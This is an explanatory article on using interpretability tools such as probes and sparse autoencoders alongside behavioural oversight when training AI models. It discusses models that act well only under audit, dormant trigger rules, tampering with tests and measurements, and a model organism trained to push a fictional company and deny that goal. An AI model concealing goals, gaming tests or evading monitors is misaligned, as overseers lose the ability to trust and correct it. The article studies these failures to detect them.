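# Combining Behavioural Oversight and Interpretability in Training AI Models

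## What behavioural oversight and interpretability each observe

Behavioural oversight and interpretability are two ways of finding out whether an AI model does what its developers want. In behavioural oversight, a person or another model scores the model's answers, using only its inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers take measurements from the numbers inside the network that produced those answers, and some of these measurements are relevant to what an overseer cares about, such as whether an answer is honest.

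The standard methods for training a language model use only behavioural evidence. If internal measurements and judgments of outputs each catch failures that the other misses, developers need to know how to use the two together in training. A developer can put an internal measurement into the reward, use it to decide which answers an expert should check, or keep it out of training so that it can still test the finished model.

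### Training a model on judged outputs

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast amount of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, responds to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

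Much of that further training consists of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The classic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three steps. First, developers train the model to imitate good answers to example questions (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the model, now called the policy, answers prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

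The reward model is usually a copy of the model from the first step with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. People supply comparisons, though, not numbers. The Bradley–Terry model of preference connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. The reward model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so wrong predictions change the scores more than right ones. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions or the loss.

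With the reward model in place, reinforcement learning maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy before this step. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits how far it can change to increase reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a strong optimiser will find answers that score well but are not good.

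The reward model uses its own internal state to compute a score, but it sees only the text of the prompt and the answer, not the policy's internal state. The newer variants that Lambert describes also judge the policy only by its text. Developers often replace the human judge with a language model, since a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the judging model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Rubrics give the judge a list of criteria for each prompt. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip the reward model and reward answers that pass an automatic check.

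The overseer is the person or system that scores the model's outputs. Some outputs are too long or too technical for an overseer to judge reliably without help, and methods that try to solve this problem are called scalable oversight.

### Black-box and white-box access

Researchers borrowed the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how the output would change if those numbers changed), plus the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access,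 which covers information about how a company built and deployed the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

An examiner's level of access to the model determines which methods they can use. Black-box access is enough to run test sets and to write prompts by hand to provoke bad behaviour. Searches guided by gradients, most interpretability methods and further training require more access, though not strictly a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which an auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot take the weights away.

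*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three levels of model access. In both schemes, a partial view of activations counts as grey-box access. This section uses a cruder split, based on the kind of evidence rather than the amount of access. Any measurement from activations or weights counts as white-box evidence, even if the person taking it could see nothing else.

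Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at length. This chain of thought is hard to classify because it is neither the final answer nor a reading of the network's internals. It is text that the model writes, so it counts here as behavioural evidence. Charnock and colleagues also treat it this way, noting that black-box evaluators sometimes get chains of thought alongside outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that reading a chain of thought does not use model internals, "at least not directly".

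Others prefer a finer division:

- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives chain of thought its own glossary entry, separate from black-box access.
- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, class chain-of-thought monitors as black-box but set them apart from "action-only" monitors, which see what an AI agent did and not the reasoning behind it.
- *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates three tiers of monitoring, for the answer text, the written reasoning and the activations.
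- *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes the distinction formal. Its chain-of-thought monitor has the input and the written reasoning, and its activation monitor has both of those plus the internal state. The gap between the best possible versions of the two depends on how much the internal state adds once the input and the reasoning are already known.

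### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers, a vector, for every token. Interpretability researchers call the running sequence of these vectors the residual stream. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, in two steps that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes out as

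x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives this sum with the caveat that it omits the rescaling real models apply along the way. In a toy model whose vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, a token might enter as (0.5, 0.1). If attention adds (0.7, 0.6) and the feed-forward block adds (0.3, −0.2), the stream then holds (1.5, 0.5).

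Nothing about the pair (1.5, 0.5) is legible by itself. A probe is a small classifier that turns such a vector into an estimate of one property, for example whether the model is stating something it represents as false. The simplest kind, the linear probe, works at a single layer and a single token. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds a constant and applies the same sigmoid as before:

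score = σ(w·h + b)

Suppose the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For the activation h = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, a strong signal that the property is present. For h = (0.2, 0.9), the sum is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, and the score is about 0.27. The learned weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as an activation moves along it.

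To set w and b, researchers run the model on texts already labelled for whether the property holds, record the activations, and fit the probe to predict the labels from them. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it doesn't change the model. Because the fitting requires labels, researchers can only probe for properties they have thought to define and label.

A probe can serve as a lie detector by flagging statements the model represents as false. For their lie detector, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model has answered, and fill in the reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." They then take the difference between the probe's two scores, which removes any bias that the conversation as a whole gives to the score. They also use probes far larger than linear ones, including a small transformer that takes in activations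 from many tokens and several layers at once.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels and no concept chosen in advance. The motivation is a hypothesis called superposition, under which a network can represent more features than its vectors have numbers, as long as only a few features are active at any one time. If the hypothesis is true, each number in a vector will mix several meanings, which the autoencoder tries to separate.

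A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its first layer, the encoder, converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers called latents. Its second layer, the decoder, stores one direction per latent and rebuilds the activation by adding up those directions, each scaled by its latent. A common training objective is

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the latents)

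with latents that cannot go below zero. The second term makes activity expensive, so most latents stay at zero for any given input. In the toy model, imagine a dictionary of three directions, one of them (3, 1). The activation (1.5, 0.5) is exactly half of that direction, so the encoder can describe it with one latent at 0.5 and two at zero. Real dictionaries are enormous. Sharkey and colleagues cite one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

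People usually call these latents features. After a latent is found, a researcher or, more recently, a language model reads the inputs that activate it most strongly and proposes a description, such as "the text concerns a medical dose". Sharkey and colleagues insist that this description is a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

### Measuring how good a detector is

Probes, sparse autoencoder features and human judges can all serve as detectors, and the same statistics apply to each. Here are seven made-up answers with scores from a lie detector. Answers A and E have the two probe scores worked out above.

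| Answer | In fact | Score | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.88 | yes |
| B | lie | 0.70 | yes |
| D | honest | 0.60 | yes |
| C | lie | 0.40 | no |
| E | honest | 0.27 | no |
| F | honest | 0.15 | no |
| G | honest | 0.05 | no |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. Here it flags two of the three lies, so the TPR is 67%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good cases that it flags. Here it flags one of the four honest answers, so the FPR is 25%. Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the flag on answer D, which brings the FPR to zero without lowering the TPR. Lowering it to 0.35 flags the third lie as well, but D remains flagged.

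AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The table contains 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a lie and an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Random guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor TPR at the very low false positive rates that busy systems need, so careful papers report both measures.

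### Three uses of the same signal

A developer with a working detector can use it in training, monitoring or an audit. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes all three uses for lie detectors, with different expectations for each.

Monitoring happens while the model is in use and doesn't change its weights. The detector scores each answer, or each step that an AI agent takes. If the score is high, the system blocks the answer or step, or a person reviews it. The main difficulty is the number of flagged answers that someone has to sort through. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a lie, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 lies and 999 honest answers.

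Before a model is released, auditors gather evidence on whether it is safe enough to deploy. They can work slowly, and a false alarm takes up their time but does not interrupt a customer. However, Charnock and colleagues report that companies frequently restrict outside evaluators to black-box queries. They propose three levels of access to match the wording of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. White-box access belongs to the top level, which corresponds to what the code calls "more innovative" rather than to current best practice.

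When developers use a detector's score in training, it changes the model, either as part of the reward or by influencing the labels that the reward model learns from. Training then favours whatever scores well, and the policy can score well by improving or by evading the detector. A detector that is adequate for evaluation may therefore fail once a model trains against it, so FAR.AI's piece sets a higher standard for this use than for the other two. Held-out checks, which developers keep out of training, avoid this pressure, but researchers disagree about which internal signals to reserve for them.

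## Why identical behaviour can hide different reasoning

Suppose developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which are right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to describe two models that the training could produce. One predicts whether the code is correct, while the other predicts what the engineer would say about it. They give the same answers on all the training code and differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the developers most need help.

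The argument for looking inside models starts from pairs like this one. It has four premises:

1. A behavioural score depends, by definition, only on a model's inputs and outputs.
2. Two models can give the same outputs on every input the overseer sees.
3. Those two models can still behave differently on other inputs.
4. Something in their activations or weights shows which model is which.

Whether a model's internals give the difference away is a question for experiment, and the answer seems to vary with the kind of difference.

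### Why equal outputs mean equal scores

Write M(x) for the answer that a model M gives to an input x, and g(x, M(x)) for the overseer's score. Let S be the set of inputs the overseer sees. If

M₁(x) = M₂(x) for every x in S

then

g(x, M₁(x)) = g(x, M₂(x)) for every x in S

because g has the same two arguments on both sides. Any total, average or comparison of the scores comes out equal as well. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them M(x) has to stand for the probabilities of all possible answers, and the two models then have the same average score. The KL penalty doesn't break the tie, since it too depends only on output probabilities.

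The two models would get the same score g even if a committee of experts with unlimited time assigned it. Some oversight methods have a judge question the model, or have two models argue about an answer. These methods can distinguish the original pair, but only because each new question adds an input to S.

When different models would score equally well, the training method's biases determine which one it produces. These include the starting weights, the order of the examples, and any tendency of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to improve the score) to reach some solutions before others. These biases may favour the model developers want, perhaps because checking code requires a simpler mechanism than imitating an engineer who checks code. But a language model has already learned to predict what people write in its early training, which could favour imitation.

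### Two ways for a bad model to score well

In one kind of failure, the overseer cannot tell how good an output is. For example, a reviewer may miss a security hole in a program, or a model may tell a lie in exactly the same words as an honest mistake. A good model might well give a different and better answer to the same prompt, but the overseer gives both answers the same score.

In the other kind, the output the auditor sees is fine, but the model's output under other conditions would not be. For example, a model might write secure code when it predicts a close audit and insert vulnerabilities when it does not. Every program the auditor reads is then secure, and the auditor is right to approve each one.

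Scalable oversight, in its usual sense, only helps overseers judge difficult outputs, for example by giving them better tools or an AI assistant. Even a perfect judge of outputs couldn't detect a model that behaves well only during audits, because the model hasn't yet produced the bad outputs. To detect such a model, developers need a wider range of test inputs or another kind of evidence.

A single model can have both problems at different times. During training, the code checker's answers are all correct and the engineer can confirm them, so the only problem is the answers it would give about other code. Once developers use it on that other code, it gives wrong answers and the engineer can't tell that they are wrong.

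### Marks's classifier problem

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks turned the argument into a concrete problem, which Marks called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. It assumes the worst about behavioural evidence, namely that it is of no use at all, and asks what a researcher could still do. An instance of the problem has three parts:

- a classification task, described in words, which fixes the correct label for every input
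- two classifiers, one that performs the intended task and one that performs a different but related task
- an ambiguous set of inputs, on which the two classifiers always agree

The researcher has to work out which classifier is more accurate across the whole task, and can study the internal states of both as they process ambiguous inputs. In the hard version, these are the only task inputs the researcher has. In the relaxed version, the researcher also has inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but is not given the correct labels, since the researcher could then just count errors. Both versions allow general text, such as the underlying language model's pretraining data.

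For the code checker, the hard version would include only programs that the engineer can judge. The relaxed version would add an unlabelled mix of sound programs and programs with subtle bugs.

### SHIFT, a worked case from 2024

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) solved a simple case of this problem with a method they named Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fitted sorting by profession and sorting by gender equally well.

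To see which task the classifier had learned, the researchers tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the person's profession only 62% of the time.

SHIFT is a way to find and repair this fault without the balanced data. The first step is to find which sparse autoencoder features the classifier relies on. For each feature, the researchers estimated

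effect = (loss with the feature set to zero) − (loss as it stands)

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. A large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Running the model again for every feature would be slow, but the gradient gives an approximation:

effect ≈ gradient × (0 − feature's value)

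If a feature has the value 2 and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.3, removing the feature would raise the loss by an estimated −0.3 × −2 = 0.6. To make the estimate more accurate, the researchers used gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

This left 67 features. In the second step, the researchers read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, for example because a feature promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. In the third step, they fixed those 55 at zero. As an optional fourth step, they retrained the classifier on the original biographies with those features still at zero.

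| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Correct on male professors and female nurses | Correct on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

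The first two columns show the published results. The last two are calculated from them, using the fact that the four groups are equal in size and the two tasks give the same answer for half of the people and opposite answers for the other half. After retraining, the repaired classifier predicted profession as well as one trained on balanced data, although it had never been trained on a labelled example of a male nurse.

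The derived columns also show that, on the kind of biography used in training, the original classifier was right 99.3% of the time and the ideal classifier, trained on balanced data, 92.4%. Gender is an easier cue than profession, and in that data it predicted the label perfectly. A developer who chose between the two classifiers by their accuracy on such biographies would have picked the wrong one. Assuming that the two behave identically can therefore overstate the behavioural score, even though the assumption sounds pessimistic.

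The autoencoder features mattered to the result. When the researchers tried the same steps with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they chose which 55 neurons to remove using the balanced labels, which the method is meant to work without, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. A rival method, which trained a classifier on how closely the model's representations matched a list of named concepts, reached 83.3%.

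The task was in some ways easier than the general problem. A person reading the features needed no special insight to distinguish gender from profession. The researchers also interpreted the features with passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text that surely includes some female professors. This arguably moves the experiment towards the relaxed version, but Marks replies that a feature for female pronouns would have been recognisable from the training biographies alone. That seems right for gender but less certain for subtler cues. However, the lack of a good classifier to compare with the suspect one if anything made the task harder.

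*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes SHIFT as a method for removing features that respond to irrelevant cues, such as feminine pronouns. Later experiments moved from classifiers to language models that conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Sparse autoencoders and a related technique recovered the word. Methods that used only the model's outputs also recovered it, so the model's behaviour did not fully hide the word.

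### Whether wider testing would separate the models

It would be a strange coincidence if two large models agreed exactly on a broad set of inputs but differed badly elsewhere, unless something in training had caused it. An obvious response to the argument that identical behaviour can hide different reasoning is therefore to test models on more inputs.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if two models behave identically on a finite set of tests but differently outside it, no procedure that uses only the test results can tell them apart. This conclusion nearly restates its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as conditional. The theorem doesn't show that training tends to produce such pairs.

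In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent meets later. One agent always avoids lava. Another takes the safe path when guardrails are dense, as they are in the tests, and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Testing on more layouts of the same kind would never distinguish the two agents, but a single layout without guardrails might.

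In the other example, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model's behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. Here too, the right extra test exposes the model if a tester thinks of it.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour under test can differ from behaviour in use:

difference ≤ √(2 × I)

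The difference is the total variation distance between the model's actions in tests and in real use, which ranges from 0 to 1. I is the information, in natural-log units, that the model's input carries about which setting it is in. If I is 0.02, the difference can be at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. If tests are indistinguishable from real use, the difference is zero. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but the limit applies to average behaviour. A rule that takes effect on one real input in a million barely changes the average and could still do serious harm.

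Wider testing therefore rules out many bad candidates and makes the remaining bad ones less likely. These have triggers that are rare or that no tester imagined, and they are also difficult cases for interpretability.

### Rules that leave no trace in activations

*Sparse Feature Circuits* succeeded because the classifier used gender on every biography, so the faulty reasoning was present even when the answer was right. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) states the general principle behind the hope of detecting hidden reasoning, that a model has to represent a secret internally in order to use it. One of the paper's test models had learned the user's gender and denied knowing it when asked, but the secret could be recovered from its internal states.

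*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) examines whether a model's internal states can show if it is hiding an answer or does not know it, which outputs alone cannot show. The method gives the model a question with several candidate answers and uses its internal states to identify which one it recognises as correct. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 across every form of concealment tested. After the knowledge was removed through a procedure called unlearning, recognition fell to the level found for questions the model had never been able to answer.

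A rule that is not in use on any input the overseer sees is a different matter. Take two networks that share a unit with the value

u = max(0, 5t − 4)

where t is 1 if the input contains a certain trigger phrase and 0 if it does not. Each network adds v × u to the score of some harmful action. In the safe network v is 0, and in the dangerous one v is 10.

Without the trigger phrase, 5t − 4 is −4, so u is 0 and v × u is 0 in both networks. The networks then compute exactly the same numbers and differ only in the stored weight v, so no probe, autoencoder or other method that reads activations can tell them apart on these inputs. With the phrase, u becomes 1, and the dangerous network adds 10 to the score of the harmful action.

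Further training on inputs without the phrase would not help either. The gradient for v is proportional to u, which is zero, so v does not change unless the developers also apply a general penalty on large weights. This is true whether the training signal comes from outputs or activations.

Real networks are less tidy than this, because many use smooth functions that seldom reach exactly zero, and a trigger may be partly active on related inputs. A dormant rule could therefore leave a faint trace. A model that constantly checks whether it is under test would leave a stronger one, since the check has to run on every input even if the result is always yes. To find a truly dormant rule, however, researchers have to analyse the weights directly or search for an input that activates it. White-box access includes the weights, so the argument for interpretability still holds, but monitoring activations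 on ordinary inputs is not enough.

### Telling what is true from what people think is true

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examines a case where the difference in reasoning is always active but may still be unreadable. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to forecast what the camera will show. The system then carries out whichever actions lead to a forecast that looks good to people.

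Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the resulting footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering in its internal state. So the developers add a second component, the reporter, which reads that state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on simple scenarios where people are sure of the answer.

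Two reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that answer. Both give the same answers on the training set, so they have the same loss. If the people who write the labels make even a few mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistakes.

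The reporter in this example already has full access to the predictor's internals. What the developers lack is a label that distinguishes the two reporters, and Christiano and colleagues go through several attempts to produce one:

- A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. But a reporter could learn to reason as a very thorough person would, and it would still miss tricks that no person could understand.
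- AI assistants could help people to understand more. But gradient descent may find knowledge more cheaply than any process of explanation, which would leave the predictor ahead.
- People could adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then nobody would know how to use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch.

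Other proposals keep the same labels and try to make training favour the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds consistent with the footage. These counterexamples are all theoretical. The method rules out a strategy if it could fail in one conceivable case, so it shows little about how often training would go wrong in practice.

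Friedl and colleagues later formalised the problem and proved two results. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or a simulator. The second result applies only to training methods that don't favour one model over another when both perform equally well. Gradient descent surely does favour some models, but nobody has shown whether it favours honest models or simulators. Both results cover only feedback on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability as one direction for future work.

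The main question is whether interpretability can supply that feedback. Suppose a researcher applies SHIFT to the vault's reporter and finds a feature that is active when a statement is true. A feature for "a well-informed person would believe this" would be active on the same statements, at least among those the researcher can check. The researcher therefore can't tell from the feature's activity which of the two it represents, which is the same problem they had with the reporter's behaviour. Dingeto's recognition scores have the same limit, because calculating them required questions with known answers, and on such questions the truth and informed opinion agree.

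A similar ambiguity can arise even when researchers can see a whole network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It then tested two incompatible accounts of how the network computed XOR and found that the network implemented both perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the field's failures to this problem of recorded computation fitting more than one explanation. It recommends asking questions whose answers depend on which explanation is right, which applies the advice to test more widely to the inside of the network.

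Besides listing the inputs that activate a feature, researchers can trace what the feature depends on and what it influences. A feature for human opinion presumably draws on information about what people can observe, which a feature for truth need not do. It would be a warning sign if the expertise of the person asking changed the reporter's verdict and not just its wording. Finding a feature for human opinion would prove little, because any good language model needs to represent what people believe. Researchers have to show that the reporter's answer depends on that feature. This is possible in principle, and SHIFT's first step measures this kind of dependence, but the 2024 experiment did not test it on anything as subtle as truth.

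### Why measurement tampering may be easier

The vault also suggests a narrower problem, which is detecting when a model has interfered with its developers' instruments. Developers who can do this may not need to read everything that the model represents as true. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements at once to create the appearance of a good result. An everyday example would be a coding model that rewrites the tests so that its program passes.

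Marks considers this the most promising place to apply interpretability. A classifier that reports what the camera shows must depend on the camera for every input, whereas one that reports where the diamond is need not. A person can also recognise the concept "camera" in a feature, and can distinguish it from "diamond" much more easily than they can distinguish "true" from "what people think is true".

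Roger and colleagues add two arguments, which they call speculative. Both require more than one measurement. First, failed tampering tends to leave evidence, such as mismatched footage when a thief disables only one of two cameras. Second, measurements agree for different reasons in honest and dishonest cases. Two cameras normally both show a diamond because there is one, but after successful tampering they agree because someone has faked both. A model that predicts the footage may reproduce that difference in its internal computation.

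Researchers built four datasets to test the idea. In the simplest, each example is a short program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault, followed by three measurements: the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether a printout mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the printout, so all three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone.

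The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, in which tampering never occurred, and 20,000 untrusted ones without correct labels. Tampering succeeded in about 2,000 of the untrusted programs, and 8,000 had three positive measurements and a real diamond. This matches the relaxed version of Marks's problem, because the detector can learn from disputed inputs but not from their labels.

The most consistent technique used the roughly 3,000 untrusted programs whose measurements disagreed. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe on its activations to separate these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. They hoped that successful tampering would produce activations similar to those produced by tampering that had partly failed.

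Results varied by dataset. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the probe for inconsistency did best but fell well short of a probe trained on correct labels. The inconsistency probe also beat the baselines on an artificial text-editing task. On the fourth dataset, where the task was to judge whether a function that passed its tests was correct, no technique improved much on the baselines.

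The failure on the function dataset matters because that dataset is the closest of the four to a problem developers already face. The dataset also lacks the structure that was supposed to make tampering detectable. A function that passes some tests and fails others is usually just incorrect, and its mixed results are not evidence of an attempt to deceive. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their techniques or their datasets caused the failure. They also used only fixed examples, so no model in these experiments had an incentive to tamper in ways the detectors would miss.

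## Experiments in which internal signals catch what the transcript does not show

In the tampering datasets, the researchers knew whether the diamond was still in the vault. To test a lie detector, researchers also need to know what the model believes. If a model denies having a hidden goal and a probe scores the denial as honest, the probe may have failed, or the model may not know that it has the goal.

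Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods. They avoid the word "deception" because it usually implies an intention to mislead. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, even if the statement is true. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia tells a knowing falsehood if it answers "Canberra".

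Any one of three kinds of evidence is enough for them to credit a model with a belief:

1. Contextual evidence: the conversation so far clearly establishes the statement, for example because a tool has returned it.
2. Neutral elicitation: the model affirms the statement with high probability once researchers remove a pressure that they would expect to push it towards the opposite answer.
3. Training-instilled belief: the model does well on training data that it could only have learned by taking the statement as true.

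A knowing falsehood is contextual if the transcript contains evidence of it, and introspective otherwise. An agent that sees its tests fail and reports that they passed has told a contextual falsehood, which any careful reader can spot. A false denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because an honest model with no hidden goal would say the same thing.

Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect than introspective ones. Anyone can label a contextual falsehood from the transcript, and the label is the same whichever model the probe reads. To label an introspective falsehood, researchers have to establish what that particular model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes also worked on introspective ones.

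### Training a lie detector on contradictions

The FIBS training set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts end in a falsehood. About three-quarters come from existing datasets that mark each answer as honest or dishonest. The researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". A "No" is a falsehood after an honest answer but an admission after a dishonest one, so a probe can't separate these cases just by noticing an earlier lie or reading the last word.

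Most of the remaining transcripts come from models playing deception games, lying under pressure or continuing a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved badly. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The data is mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning.

They trained four kinds of probe, all of which use six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

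| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it works | AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | The last one | Averages linear probes from separate layers | 92.5% |
| MLP ensemble | The last one | Averages small two-layer networks from separate layers | 95.6% |
| EFC | The final question and reply | Compresses the layers, then scores the average of the compressed numbers and how they vary together | 99.7% |
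| Axial | The final question and reply | A small transformer that combines information across tokens, then across layers | 99.8% |

These figures are for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, and the first two are averages over the single-layer probes in each ensemble. The held-out transcripts come from the same 28 families as the training data, so the scores are little evidence of performance on new kinds of lie.

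### Two models that give the same denial

Hollinsworth and colleagues used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, for the hardest test. They trained one to steer questions about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. It learned by matching the output probabilities of a copy whose instructions stated the goal, but it never saw those instructions itself.

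The model pursued the goal only when its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) identified the user as an enterprise customer. With such a prompt, it recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 relevant questions and denied the goal in all 92 interrogations. When given a secret password, it admitted the goal 99 times out of 100, which is good evidence that it knew about the goal.

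A second model organism, which lacked this goal, gave the same denial truthfully. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a judge reading only the text would have had no basis for telling them apart. The axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

However, two networks with different training differ in many ways, so the probe might have detected some difference other than lying. Another test used only the Bird Labs model and compared its false denials of its own goal with its true denials of other model organisms' goals. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.7%, although the denials were responses to different questions.

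Changing the customer from enterprise to free removes both differences, because the network and the questions stay the same while the denial becomes true. At a threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies, the probe flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials. Those denials still tended to score higher than the model's other honest answers (an AUROC of 75%), so some trace of the goal may have remained. Together, the three comparisons make lying the most plausible explanation of the probe's scores for this organism. As with other dormant rules, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would find almost nothing.

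### What the model's own probabilities give away

The other seven organisms in the test came from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. On these the probe did less well, and Hollinsworth and colleagues compared it with a much simpler measure, the model's self-report. They asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

self-report = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

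from the probabilities that the model gave to each reply. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 99.9% after an honest denial and 98% after a lie. A reader would almost always see "Yes" in both cases, but the score rises from −6.9 to −3.9.

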